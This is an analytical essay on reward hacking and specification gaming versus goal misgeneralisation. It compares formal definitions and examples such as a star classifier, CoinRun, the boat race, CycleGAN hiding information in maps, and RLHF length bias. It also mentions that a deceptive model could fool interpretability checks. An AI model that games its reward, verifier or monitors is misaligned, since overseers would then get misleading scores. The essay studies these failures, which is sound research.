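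*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines the problem formally without assuming that the reward is at fault. It considers agents trained in an imperfect model of the world, such as a robot in a simulator. The definition keeps the reward fixed and compares two transition models, which describe how situations follow one another. The pair is exploitable if one policy is better than another under the first model but worse under the second.

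This definition also fixes the starting distribution, so the star task needs another adjustment. Every episode now begins with a blank screen, and the first transition brings up an image. In the training model, the blank screen never leads to a star in the top left, while in deployment it sometimes does. The reward for a correct label is the same in both, so replacing an imperfect shape rule with the location rule exploits a mistaken model of the world rather than a mistaken reward. The paper similarly suggests that goal misgeneralisation can be read as exploiting a training-time model of deployment.

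It also proves that for any exploitable pair of transition models, there is a second reward function that forms a hackable pair with the original one. The converse is false. Every exploitable pair can therefore be redescribed as reward hacking, though the second reward function is a mathematical construction and need not be one that any designer had in mind. The same accuracies support both descriptions, and the mathematics doesn't determine which one gets the cause right.

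### Ignoring small disagreements

The cats and dogs suggest that a definition should ignore trivial disagreements, and there are two proposals for how. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* introduces a tolerance, *ε*, and requires both the gain under one model and the loss under the other to exceed it. Skalse and colleagues suggest, as future work, applying a tolerance only to the difference in true reward. With a tolerance of two percentage points, the proposals give different answers:

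| Switch | Training gain | Deployment loss | Both must exceed 2 | Only the loss must exceed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between the cat and dog classifiers | 0.5 | 1.6 | Not a hack | Not a hack |
| Imperfect shape rule to cue rule | 1 | 49 | Not a hack | Hack |
| Weaker shape rule to weaker cue rule | 5 | 40 | Hack | Hack |

The version in the last column seems better for shortcuts. A gain of one point can be enough for training to favour the cue, and a loss of 49 points is serious however small the gain.

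### Comparing with a reference policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that unhackability is too strict a requirement for a proxy. They want a definition of reward hacking that excludes absurd proxies, because optimising the exact opposite of the true reward gives terrible results but doesn't hack a reasonable proxy. The definition should also specify how bad the results must be, since a mediocre policy isn't necessarily a hack.

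Their solution to both problems is a base policy, which represents the ordinary behaviour that designers have in mind when they write a reward. A proxy qualifies if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy gets less true reward than the base policy:

*J*(*π*, true reward) < *J*(*π*_base, true reward)

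One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers. The proxy is average speed, and the true reward is the negative of total commuting time. The two are correlated under typical human driving. When optimised for the proxy, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps, so motorway traffic moved freely while cars on the ramps waited. The true reward fell from about −2,280 under the base policy to about −57,380. It also fell below the base policy's level in the other four environments they tried, one of which involved training a language model against a reward model.

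The cue rule, with 100% accuracy in training and 50% in deployment, is reward hacking if the reference is a classifier that gets 70% in deployment. If the reference also gets 50%, the cue rule isn't reward hacking, because the inequality is strict. The network, its training and its mistakes are the same in both cases.

Classifiers often have no obvious reference to be compared with. A language model usually has one, the model before reinforcement learning. An image classifier typically starts from random weights, and an untrained network with two possible answers gets about 50% by guessing. A hospital might prefer to compare an X-ray classifier with its doctors or its previous software. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) sets its threshold for harm at what would happen if nobody deployed the agent. That seems a sensible reference for a hospital,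 but it measures whether the classifier did damage, not whether it hacked its reward.

The star classifier scored 51.0%, slightly better than guessing, so it doesn't count as a reward hacker if guessing is the reference. The network trained on coloured digits does count, because it scored 23.7%, far worse than guessing. But much of the difference between the scores comes from the tests. The researchers reversed the usual link between colour and label in the digit test, whereas the shapes in the star test could appear anywhere. If colour had been random in the digit test, a network that relied on it would have scored about 50%.

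Laidlaw and colleagues' definition covers the tie, which Skalse and colleagues' definition does not. They call a proxy hackable if *at least one* policy that maximises it does worse than the base policy on the true reward. When the perfect shape rule and the cue rule both score 100% in training, both maximise the proxy. If the base policy's true score is 70%, the proxy is hackable because the cue rule's is only 50%.

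The gap between the definitions narrows further if the set of policies includes the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies Skalse and colleagues' definition to a set of two policies, the optimised one and a reference. If the reference classifier is 70% accurate in both training and deployment, switching to the cue rule raises training accuracy to 100% and lowers deployment accuracy to 50%, so the switch is a hack under the 2022 definition too.

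Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, however, relies on the same unstated step. On the training images alone, the proxy and the true reward are equal for every answer, so they correlate perfectly and optimising one can't harm the other. We therefore need to use the pool of familiar and unfamiliar images again. If the base policy guesses at random on that pool, the correlation between the two rewards is 0.58, so training accuracy qualifies as a proxy.

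The traffic and star examples also differ in what breaks the correlation. In the traffic simulator, the policy broke it by having cars stop indefinitely on an on-ramp. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so their behaviour didn't show that average speed would be misleading there. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that the correlation condition puts no limit on how far the rewards diverge in situations that the reference policy never visits. In the star example, the researchers broke the correlation by putting stars in the top left, and the classifier had no influence over which images it was given.

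The remedy Laidlaw and colleagues propose depends on this. They penalise a policy for moving away from the base policy's situations and actions, and their guarantee covers only policies that stay within the base policy's existing behaviour. Keeping a classifier's answers close to those of a base classifier on the training images would not constrain its answers for stars in new corners.

### Shortcuts and Goodhart's law

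Skalse and colleagues connect their work to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking success once something optimises it. They cite Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), which describes four ways this can happen. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) lists them as regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Shortcuts fit some of these categories much better than others.

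The regressional variant comes from noise in the score. When a score is partly luck, the highest one is probably lucky. Someone who trains a hundred classifiers and keeps the one with the best training accuracy should expect it to do slightly worse on new images. This describes overfitting, but not the pneumonia classifier, whose accuracy wasn't due to luck. The hospital where a scan was taken predicted pneumonia both in the training scans and in new scans from the same hospitals.

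In the extremal variant, a relationship that holds for ordinary scores breaks down for very high ones. The coloured digits fit this variant well. Reading the digits would help a network just as much in the test as in training, but because of the mislabelled images, it could reach only about 75% in training that way. To score higher, it had to use colour or memorise examples, and neither would help in the test. The star task doesn't fit, because a network can reach 100% in training without using location.

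The causal variant applies when a proxy and a goal are correlated but changing the proxy doesn't bring about the goal. For example, cows often appear with grass, but laying turf doesn't produce cows. This variant is the closest match for most input-cue shortcuts, and it explains why a classifier gives a wrong answer when the cue is changed. But the proxy here is a feature of the input, and someone else usually changes it, such as the researchers who pasted a source tag onto a picture of a Ferrari.

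The adversarial variant requires someone with their own goals who exploits the measure. A photographer who knows about the shortcut, for example, could add the tag to pictures of cars so that the classifier labels them as horses. But in that case the photographer is the one doing the gaming, and the classifier is their target.

*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* also describes a proof by Wang and Huang that an agent optimising a limited evaluation signal must put too little effort into qualities the signal doesn't measure. The proof presumably applies where those qualities compete for the agent's effort. It doesn't apply to every classifier. For example, the convolutional network in the star task recognised shapes even in corners that its training score didn't cover.

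### Definitions from 2025 and 2026

Some recent definitions are much simpler than the two above. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), hacking occurs when the proxy reward for some action in some situation is far higher than the true reward. The boat qualifies, since hitting targets in the lagoon earned points without advancing it in the race. The star classifier doesn't, because every label that earned a point was correct. The coloured digits qualify because training gave full marks for matching the wrong labels on the mislabelled quarter. That would have happened even if the digits had been grey, so they qualify regardless of the colour shortcut.

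*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* treats reward hacking as a property of the evaluator rather than the agent, and measures it by the gap between the evaluator's score and true quality. If the evaluator is the accuracy check on images from the training corners, the star classifier scores 100% but its true quality is 51%, so the gap is 49 points. This definition easily covers shortcuts, but it also covers anything else that makes a score misleading.

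*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reserves "reward hacking" for learning to exploit a misspecified reward during reinforcement learning, and studies specification gaming in deployment, where a model exploits flaws in the task it has been given. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) applies the formal definition to deployment by treating the user's prompt as the proxy and the user's intention as the true reward. Neither account covers an ordinary image classifier, which isn't trained by reinforcement learning and doesn't receive a prompt. One could treat the 4,000 star images as a prompt that conveyed the designers' intention badly, but neither paper makes that argument.

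*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) defines a hack as a wrong response that a verifier accepts. The verifier is an automatic check, such as a set of tests for code, that determines a language model's rewards. Let *p* be the share of responses that the verifier accepts, and *q* the share of those that are hacks. The share of all responses that are correct is then *p*(1 − *q*), provided the verifier never rejects a correct one.

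Suppose the verifier accepts 60 responses out of 100 and 6 of them are hacks, which leaves 54 correct. Later it accepts 70, of which 21 are hacks and 49 are correct. The reward has gone up and the number of correct responses has gone down, so these two stages of training are a hackable pair in Skalse and colleagues' sense. If only 14 of the 70 were hacks, 56 would be correct. There would be more than twice as many hacks as before, yet both scores would have improved. Moya and colleagues proved that, in an idealised version of training, a pair of the first kind appears exactly when, at some moment,

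*p* × (rate of change of *q*) > (1 − *q*) × (rate of change of *p*)

which means that the correct responses lost to hacking outnumber those gained from higher acceptance.

They also proved that nobody can tell from the training record alone whether any hacks exist, even if it includes every prompt, response, verdict and gradient. The record would look the same if all the accepted responses were correct, so somebody has to check some responses independently.

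By this definition, the star classifier did no reward hacking in training, because the "verifier" compared its labels with the correct ones and accepted only matches.

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, come closest to defining a shortcut and a hack as the same thing. They gave language models facts about some trains, including which ones were going east, and asked for a general rule, such as that a train goes east if it has a red car. A verifier that only tests the answer on the given trains also accepts a list of the eastbound trains by name, so the researchers renamed the trains and tested the same answer again. The red-car rule still works, but the list fails. They call an answer that passes the first test and fails the second a "reward shortcut", and classify it as reward hacking.

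This is very close to how Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut, except that renamed trains replace the out-of-distribution test. But the original task was to give a rule, so a list of trains was already a wrong answer, whereas "star" was the right answer for every picture of a star in the training set.

That difference depends on what counts as the answer. If each label is an answer, the star classifier gave no wrong answers in training. But training can also be seen as a request for a rule, with the finished network as the answer and the 4,000 images as the verifier. In that case, "go by location" is a wrong answer that the verifier accepted, like the list of trains, and it is a hack under both Moya and colleagues' definition and Helff and colleagues'.

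## Is the objective at fault, or the way the network generalises?

The main argument against classing shortcuts as gaming is that the feedback can be correct on every training example, as it was in the star task. On this view, the objective wasn't at fault, and the network generalised wrongly from those examples to new images. The boat agent is different because its game gave more points for circling than for racing.

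Experiments with game-playing agents show that a system trained on a correct objective can still do the wrong thing, as the argument requires.

### A coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) used CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and ends the level. Nothing else earns points, so the reward describes the task correctly. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. After 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, the researchers put the coin in random places that the agent could reach.

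The agent still dodged the enemies and jumped over the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. On every training level, going right had earned the same reward as going to the coin.

Since the coin had always been next to a wall, the agent might have been heading for the wall. The researchers tested this by letting it pass through the end wall, and it kept moving right all 114 times it got there. But the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and a visible coin made no significant difference to them. Training on a correct reward had therefore produced two different proxies in the same agent, with its actions based on moving right and its reward estimates based on reaching the wall.

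In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) ran their own version of the experiment and scored it differently. Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, only 3.63 percentage points more than a policy that moved and jumped to the right at random. The random policy scored 55.50% because anything that crosses a level will often bump into the coin. They think the agent did better by avoiding monsters and getting stuck less often.

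Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, and distinguish it from a failure of capability, where an agent in unfamiliar conditions dies, gets stuck or does nothing sensible. Their formal test estimates whether a path is more likely to come from an agent seeking a goal or from one following fixed reactions. They tried it on paths they had generated in a small grid. The test gave a 0.9999 probability of goal-seeking for paths that led efficiently to where the goal used to be, and 0.0674 for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route. The calculation is impractical in environments as complicated as CoinRun, so there they judged from the agent's behaviour.

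They also distinguish goal misgeneralisation from a misspecified reward by scoring the bad behaviour with the training reward. The boat's circling gets a high score, so its reward was misspecified. The CoinRun agent gets nothing for running past the coin, which makes its failure goal misgeneralisation. The star classifier's failure is of the same kind, since calling a star a moon would have increased its training loss.

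This shows that the reward formula was right, but it doesn't show what caused the failure. The CoinRun agent received no reward in levels with a misplaced coin during training, so the formula's rewards for those levels can't have influenced what it learned.

### Correct feedback can fit more than one goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Rohin Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) explain why a correct specification isn't enough. Like D'Amour and colleagues in their work on underspecification, they start from the fact that networks with equally good training scores can behave differently elsewhere. They distinguish specification gaming, where some of the feedback is wrong, from goal misgeneralisation, where the feedback is right but fits more than one goal.

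In one of their examples, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, with a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. During training it often had a partner, a bot that knew the order, and it learned to follow the bot. When the researchers swapped in a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that one too and collected repeated penalties, even though its inputs included its past rewards. It did far worse than a policy that moved at random. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which was a failure of capability and hurt its score much less.

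Another example involves no reinforcement learning. The researchers prompted Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, to work out sums and give the answer once it knew all the values. The prompt included ten worked examples, and in each one the model had to ask for the values of exactly two unknowns. When the researchers gave it 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" The instruction was correct, but every example also fitted the rule "always ask something first".

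Shah and colleagues say a model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if the model does the corresponding task well without further tuning, whether or not it represents the goal or wants anything. They call a model capable of a task if a little further tuning would make it do the task well. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a model is capable of the intended task in new conditions but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal instead.

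In this weak sense of "goal", image classifiers can have goals too. An appendix to the paper lists a skin-lesion classifier that relied on rulers, a pneumonia classifier that relied on which hospital an X-ray came from, and a wolf classifier that relied on snow. Langosco and colleagues more cautiously limit their definition to reinforcement learning and say that goals and capabilities are hard to separate in supervised learning.

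Under the DeepMind definition, the star classifier misgeneralised its goal only if a little tuning would have taught it to recognise the shapes anywhere. A fully connected network that had learned to go by location might have had to learn shape almost from scratch, in which case its failure would be one of capability. Either way, it generalised badly from correct labels, and the argument against calling it gaming depends only on that. Someone can therefore accept the argument without classing every shortcut as goal misgeneralisation.

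### Would unlimited data fix it?

Amodei and colleagues list reward hacking separately from distributional shift, where a system meets conditions its training data didn't cover well. They consider an objective wrong if maximising it leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data".

Infinite data would help the cow classifier if they included cows on beaches, but they would not help the boat, because an agent that had explored every possible race would only have more evidence that the lagoon earns more reward. The star task's image generator would never put a star in the top left, even if it ran forever, so location would remain a perfect guide to the answer. Unlimited data fix a shortcut only if they come from the conditions in which people will use the network. The star classifier's shortcut therefore counts as a failure of generalisation under this test only if we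 already assume that the choice of images isn't part of the objective.

The same ambiguity affects a scheme used by Rudner and Toner and by Shah and colleagues. It distinguishes what the designers want (the ideal specification), what they wrote down for training (the design specification), and what the system does (the revealed specification). Shah and colleagues identify specification gaming with a gap between the ideal and design specifications, and goal misgeneralisation with a gap between the design and revealed specifications.

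Whether the objective is at fault depends on what the designers of the cow classifier specified. If they specified "label cows as cows", the classifier failed to meet the specification when it missed a cow on a beach, so it generalised badly. If they specified "make as few mistakes as possible on these photographs", the classifier met the specification, but the specification was a poor version of what they wanted. Rudner and Toner describe the objective of image classifiers in the second way, as a proxy.

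### Is the training data part of the specification?

There is a good case that the objective is at fault, because the training data help define it. The formula for cross-entropy is the same whether a network is learning to recognise cows, stars or pneumonia, so only the photographs and their labels make the task about cows. If all the cows stand on grass, the designers have described cows badly, much as the Lego robot's designers described stacking badly. Krakovna and colleagues' broad use of "task specification", which includes the training environment, also supports this view.

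*"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* goes furthest in blaming the objective. In AI safety, "outer alignment" often means getting the objective right, and "inner alignment" getting the trained system to follow it. According to the essay, if training succeeds in optimising its objective, any failure to generalise from training to deployment is an outer failure. The essay applies this to evolution, which "trained" humans to reproduce, and classes birth control as an outer failure and masturbation as an inner one. Birth control presumably counts as outer because modern contraception didn't exist while evolution was shaping us, so evolution could not select against using it.

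If we accept this, CoinRun becomes a case of misspecification, and so does every other shortcut and nearly every other failure. Suppose a classifier trained on a million varied photographs of cows misses one cow in thick fog. Someone could have added a photograph like that to the training set. Since a training set is always finite, there is a missing example for every mistake on a new image. If each missing example is a specification error, "misspecified" means little more than "went wrong after training". The only failures that wouldn't count are failures to optimise, such as when a network still gets its training images wrong. The essay's distinction is coherent, but it no longer separates the boat from the star classifier.

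Assigning an implicit reward to every training process leads to the same result. Supervised training then has a reward, each unwanted behaviour exploits it, and shortcuts become reward hacking by definition. A strong objection is that this makes the label too broad to be useful, which applies equally to counting every missing example. A much weaker one is that people don't normally describe a language model's first round of training, on large amounts of text, as having a misspecified reward. I wouldn't put much weight on that, because a loss is just a reward with the sign reversed.

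A more moderate version counts only systematic gaps in the data. If all the cows stand on grass, that reflects a pattern in how somebody collected the photographs, whereas one missing picture of a cow in fog does not. This fits ordinary usage quite well, since people would call the cow dataset biased or badly designed but wouldn't say that about a million photographs that happen to lack a foggy cow.

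Yet the star task also had a systematic gap, and the convolutional network still learned to recognise shapes from the same images with the same loss. If the images described the task wrongly, it would be odd for another network to learn the right task from them. By contrast, an agent that learned to race the boat properly would have scored lower than one that did not.

### Could the intended solution have scored as well?

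That difference suggests a better question than whether the data belong to the specification. Shah and colleagues say that in specification gaming, the behaviour that does best on the score is undesirable. So we can ask whether the intended solution could have matched the shortcut on whatever training actually scored. This often gives the same answer as asking whether the feedback was correct, but not always:

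| Case | Was the feedback correct? | Could the intended solution have scored as well in training? |
|---|---|---|
| Boat | No, it paid for circling | No |
| Coloured digits | No, a quarter of the labels were wrong | No |
| CoinRun | Yes | Yes |
| Stars and moons | Yes | Yes |
| Pneumonia and hospitals | Yes, if we trust the labels | Probably not |

Even if every label was right, training would have favoured a pneumonia classifier that used the hospital as a cue. An X-ray doesn't always show clearly whether a patient has pneumonia, so a network that also took the hospital into account would make fewer mistakes than one that looked only for signs of disease. More scans from the same two hospitals would not have changed that.

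Shah and colleagues' appendix lists this classifier under goal misgeneralisation, which makes sense if we go by the labels. But the question about scores seems a better guide, because it separates cases where training pushed the network towards the shortcut from cases where training only allowed the shortcut. By that standard, the pneumonia classifier is closer to the boat than to the star classifier.

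Sometimes a model's answer fits either diagnosis, and people outside the project can't see the facts that would settle the question. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained with human feedback, gave detailed advice when asked how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that its training contained few harmful questions, so "give an informative answer" fitted the feedback as well as the intended goal did. But OpenAI had told the people rating the answers to put helpfulness above harmlessness. If those raters would have preferred the advice on stealing, the feedback was at fault. One of InstructGPT's creators guessed that the ratings of such answers were inconsistent, and Shah and colleagues don't settle the case.

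Both faults can also occur together, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out. Designers may specify a goal imperfectly, and the system may then generalise badly from it.

*Outer vs inner misalignment*, another essay, proposes sorting failures by their main cause, which is either incorrect rewards in training or the system's inductive biases, which make it generalise in one way rather than another. This works well for the boat but less well for shortcuts, because a shortcut appears only when several conditions hold. Either moving the shapes around in training or using a convolutional design would have prevented the star classifier's failure, so neither the training data nor the architecture is obviously the main cause.

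People usually choose between blaming the objective and blaming the generalisation by judging which should have prevented the failure. *on the confusion between inner and outer misalignment* makes this explicit. Nobody thinks they should need special training data to stop a system with a narrow job from kidnapping people, so if it did, they would blame the training process and not the reward. The essay proposes deciding how to divide responsibility between the reward function and the training process. I think this is right about much of the dispute. It also means that two teams could classify the same shortcut differently without either being wrong about the network.

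### What Krakovna's list includes

Researchers' definitions leave this question open, but how they use the term might settle it. Victoria Krakovna's list of specification gaming examples is the obvious place to look. In her 2018 post announcing the list, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, she describes the category as somewhat vague but limits it to behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". She also says that specification gaming occurs when the objective is poorly specified.

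An April 2024 copy of the list *Specification Gaming Examples* has 62 entries. Most involve game-playing agents, robots or simulated creatures that found a flaw in their score or in the physics of their simulator. A few involve neither a robot nor a game.

One is CycleGAN, a system that learns to turn one kind of image into another, here aerial photographs into street maps and back. The usual method trains two networks together. One network, *F*, turns a photograph *x* into a map, and the other, *G*, turns the map back into a photograph. Part of the loss measures how far the round trip changes the photograph:

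cycle loss = average of |*G*(*F*(*x*)) − *x*|

Another part penalises maps that don't look like real maps. The idea is that if the original photograph can be recovered from the map, the map must show the right place.

But a street map leaves out most of what an aerial photograph shows, such as trees and the details of roofs. If a network drew an ordinary map, these details couldn't be recovered, and its loss would be higher. According to the list, which credits the finding to Chu and colleagues (2017), the system hid the missing information in the map in a form that people couldn't detect, and the other network used it to rebuild the photograph.

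This case resembles the boat more than the star classifier, even though no agent acts in an environment and nobody gave the system a reward in the usual sense. A map that hid no information would have scored worse, and training on more photographs of the same kind wouldn't change that. So an ordinary loss can be at fault in the same way as a reward, and the distinction between gaming and bad generalisation doesn't match the distinction between reinforcement learning and other kinds of training.

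The mushroom entry, by contrast, suggests that the fault lies in how the networks generalised. The simulated networks that relied on the alternating order of food and poison got correct feedback every time they ate something. A network that learned to tell the two apart could have done just as well, so by Shah and colleagues' standards the feedback was underspecified, not wrong. The list also includes an image classifier, produced by simulated evolution, that inferred the labels from where the images were stored on a hard drive. This is a clear input-cue shortcut, but the entry deserves little weight because its source is a Hacker News comment.

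Hackaday found the skin-lesion classifier that relied on rulers in the list in 2018. The 2022 paper, which Krakovna co-wrote, describes the classifier as goal misgeneralisation. The 2024 copy of the list no longer contains it, but links to a separate list of goal misgeneralisation examples. Researchers seem to have reclassified the case once they had a name for the other category. However, neither the list nor the paper gives a reason for the change, and the mushroom example stayed in the original list.

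So the list is weak evidence that shortcuts in general count as specification gaming. Entries must be "clearly hacks", which depends on how a behaviour strikes people. A network that ignores the mushrooms and relies on the order in which they are shown looks like a hack whether the fault lies in the objective or in the way the network generalises. I suspect the example was also included partly because it makes a good story.

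A classifier's failure to generalise can give a robot a faulty reward, as one entry shows. Researchers trained a classifier to tell images of a finished task from images of an unfinished one, and used its estimate of success as the robot's reward. The robot was supposed to push a green object onto a red marker, but it moved its arm in a peculiar way that made the classifier output a success probability of 1.0. The classifier's training data included no failures of this kind.

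### What each diagnosis recommends

If the objective is at fault, the obvious remedy is to rewrite it. When designers can't get a formula right, they can have a system learn the objective from people's judgements instead. Rudner and Toner describe an experiment in which people watched pairs of videos of a simulated robot and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. After hundreds of choices, the robot could do a backflip, which is hard to define in a formula. Rudner and Toner warn that such methods are often costly or hard to apply, and that none guarantees success.

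If the data are at fault, the remedy is to change them. Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, and the agent became much better at going to the coin. Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere in the level. But a little variety doesn't always work as well. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they spread the cheese over a wider area around that corner, the agent kept using location as a guide until the area was quite large.

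In all these experiments, the researchers knew which feature to vary. Shah and colleagues think the main difficulty with this remedy is anticipating every kind of variety that matters, and they cite spurious correlations in image datasets as evidence that people often fail to do this.

Someone who blames the mechanism can try to supervise the method as well as the answer. Shah and colleagues suggest using interpretability techniques to choose models that give good outputs for good reasons, though they warn that a deceptive model might fool those techniques too. Liu and colleagues had more concrete success with automata, where supervising the intermediate steps helped steer transformers away from shortcuts. They could do this because they knew every correct intermediate state, but nobody has a comparable list of steps for a task like recognising a cow.

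These results date from 2023 or earlier and come from small agents, so they provide little evidence about how well the remedies would work on the largest current systems. This matters less for the question of classification, because even a complete success wouldn't settle it. For example, Armstrong and colleagues used an algorithm called ACE on CoinRun. From unfamiliar levels where it received no reward, ACE produced two candidate reward functions that both fitted the training levels, one for going right and one for getting the coin. A person then looked at an image for each candidate and chose the correct one, and the agent trained further on that reward.

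| Agent | Test levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| ACE, using the average of both candidate rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose the reward | 71.70% |

ACE is proprietary and the researchers worked with the company that owns it, so independent confirmation would be useful. If the result holds, a new reward function partly fixed a failure that had occurred under a correct one. Similarly, the new losses that Puli and colleagues tried reduced shortcut learning in classifiers without changing any labels. A successful remedy doesn't show where the fault lies, because the CoinRun failure can be reduced either by changing the data, as moving the coins does, or by changing the reward, as ACE does.

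Remedies for a misspecified objective can also help with poor generalisation. Rudner and Toner present inverse reward design as a remedy for misspecification. A system using it treats its written objective as one piece of evidence about what people want, which also makes it more cautious in unfamiliar situations, where shortcuts fail. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) matches particular causes of distribution shift with particular safety problems, and argues that researchers can adapt methods for one to the other.

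The diagnosis still matters for choosing which fix to try. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of an agent that plans using learned models of the world and of reward. If its model of the world is poor, improving that model should help. But if its model of reward is systematically wrong, a better model of the world may make things worse, because the agent will plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

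We learn more about whether the objective is at fault from a remedy that can't work than from one that does. In CoinRun, adding levels with the coin in different places while keeping the original reward changes which behaviour earns the most, because an agent that only runs to the right will miss coins. In the boat race, adding new courses while keeping the original scoring would not stop the agent from circling in any course with a lagoon like the first one, because circling there would still earn more points than racing.

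## When does a shortcut become reward hacking in language models trained by reinforcement learning?

In the boat race, people decided what earned points. When developers train a language model to give answers that people like, another neural network usually scores the answers, and that network may itself have learned a shortcut. The shortcut can then be in the scoring network, while the reward hack is in the language model that learns to exploit it.

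### A score that rises with length

Reinforcement learning from human feedback has two stages. First, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer they chose. The reward model gives every answer a score *r*, and a standard formula turns two scores into a prediction:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

Training adjusts the reward model until the formula gives high probabilities to the choices people made. In the second stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

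Suppose people judge answers only by quality, but the better answers in the comparisons tend to be longer. The reward model might learn to score an answer as its quality plus 0.01 for each token (a word or part of a word). An answer of quality 7 with 200 tokens then scores 9, and one of quality 6 with 500 tokens scores 11. From these scores, the formula predicts that 88% of people would prefer the longer answer, but based on quality alone, only 27% would. The second stage therefore favours the worse answer.

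The reward model has the shortcut here, because it relies on length much as the cow classifier relied on grass. The hack is the language model's habit of writing long answers. Unlike the cow classifier, which couldn't add grass to its pictures, the language model can make its own answers longer. Length is therefore a proxy feature for the reward model and part of the proxy objective for the language model.

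A reward model can also give long answers too much reward without having learned a shortcut. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Fudan University, points out that human raters may prefer long answers because length looks like thoroughness. A reward model that learns this preference has predicted the ratings correctly, and the ratings are at fault. The language model is hacking its reward whether the error comes from the ratings or from a shortcut in the reward model.

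### When more training makes answers worse

Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score if the language model drifts too far from its original behaviour. If *β* is the strength of the penalty, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score/*β*), then rescales the results so they add up to 1. A weaker penalty shifts more probability towards high-scoring answers.

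Add a third answer to the example, with quality 2 and 100 tokens, which scores 3. Before training, the model gives this poor answer half the time, the good short one 45% of the time and the long one 5% of the time. The results for different penalties are:

| Penalty *β* | Good short answer | Long answer | Poor answer | Average quality | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45% | 5% | 50% | 4.45 | 6.10 |
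| 4 | 70% | 13% | 17% | 6.01 | 8.22 |
| 2 | 74% | 22% | 4% | 6.57 | 9.20 |
| 1 | 55% | 45% | under 1% | 6.54 | 9.89 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 86% | under 1% | 6.14 | 10.72 |

At first, quality and score rise together because the poor answer disappears. After that, the score can rise only if long answers replace good short ones, so quality falls. Researchers call this overoptimisation. According to Wang and colleagues' survey, Gao and colleagues showed that the gap between score and true quality grows predictably as optimisation gets stronger. The survey also cites evidence that retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows overoptimisation, though each round helps less.

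The formal definitions give different results for this table. Lowering the penalty from 2 to 0.5 raises the score but lowers quality, so the two policies are a hackable pair under Skalse and colleagues' definition. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, this isn't reward hacking if the original model is the reference, because even the last row has better answers than that model.

### Measuring the shortcut and the hack

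Researchers can look for a reward model's shortcuts by editing answers. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) rewrote the preferred answer in each training pair with the same content but different formatting, wordiness or tone, then measured how far the reward model's preference moved. In the example above, suppose a rater had chosen the 500-token answer, which leads by 2 points. If that answer were cut to 200 tokens without losing content, it would score 8 and trail the other answer by 1. DynaCF gives pairs like this one less weight in training, down to a tenth of normal, and repeats the check as the reward model changes.

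Researchers tested DynaCF, a new method for training reward models, on two sizes of the language model Qwen3. They used RM-Bench, where a reward model has to pick the better of two answers. On the hard questions, where surface cues are poor guides, DynaCF raised accuracy from 41.3% to 50.0% for the smaller model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for the larger one. Since guessing would get 50%, surface cues must have misled the smaller model more often than they helped it on these questions, and DynaCF only brought it up to the level of guessing. Accuracy on easy questions hardly changed.

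When the researchers measured sensitivity once, before training, and kept those weights, accuracy on the hard questions fell to 38.5%. Which examples encourage a shortcut seems to depend on what the reward model has already learned. The researchers didn't train a language model against any of these reward models, so they didn't test whether the shortcut leads to reward hacking.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) carried out both stages in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. Their reward model, CausalRM, splits its internal summary of an answer into two parts and calculates the score from only one of them. The other part is meant to absorb features such as length, and training pushes anything that predicts people's preferences out of it.

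To plant a shortcut in one test of CausalRM, researchers added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair had the phrase, that answer was the preferred one 94% of the time. On test data where the phrase was equally common in both kinds of answer, a standard reward model's accuracy was 11.4 percentage points lower than after training on clean data. CausalRM's accuracy fell by 1.7 points.

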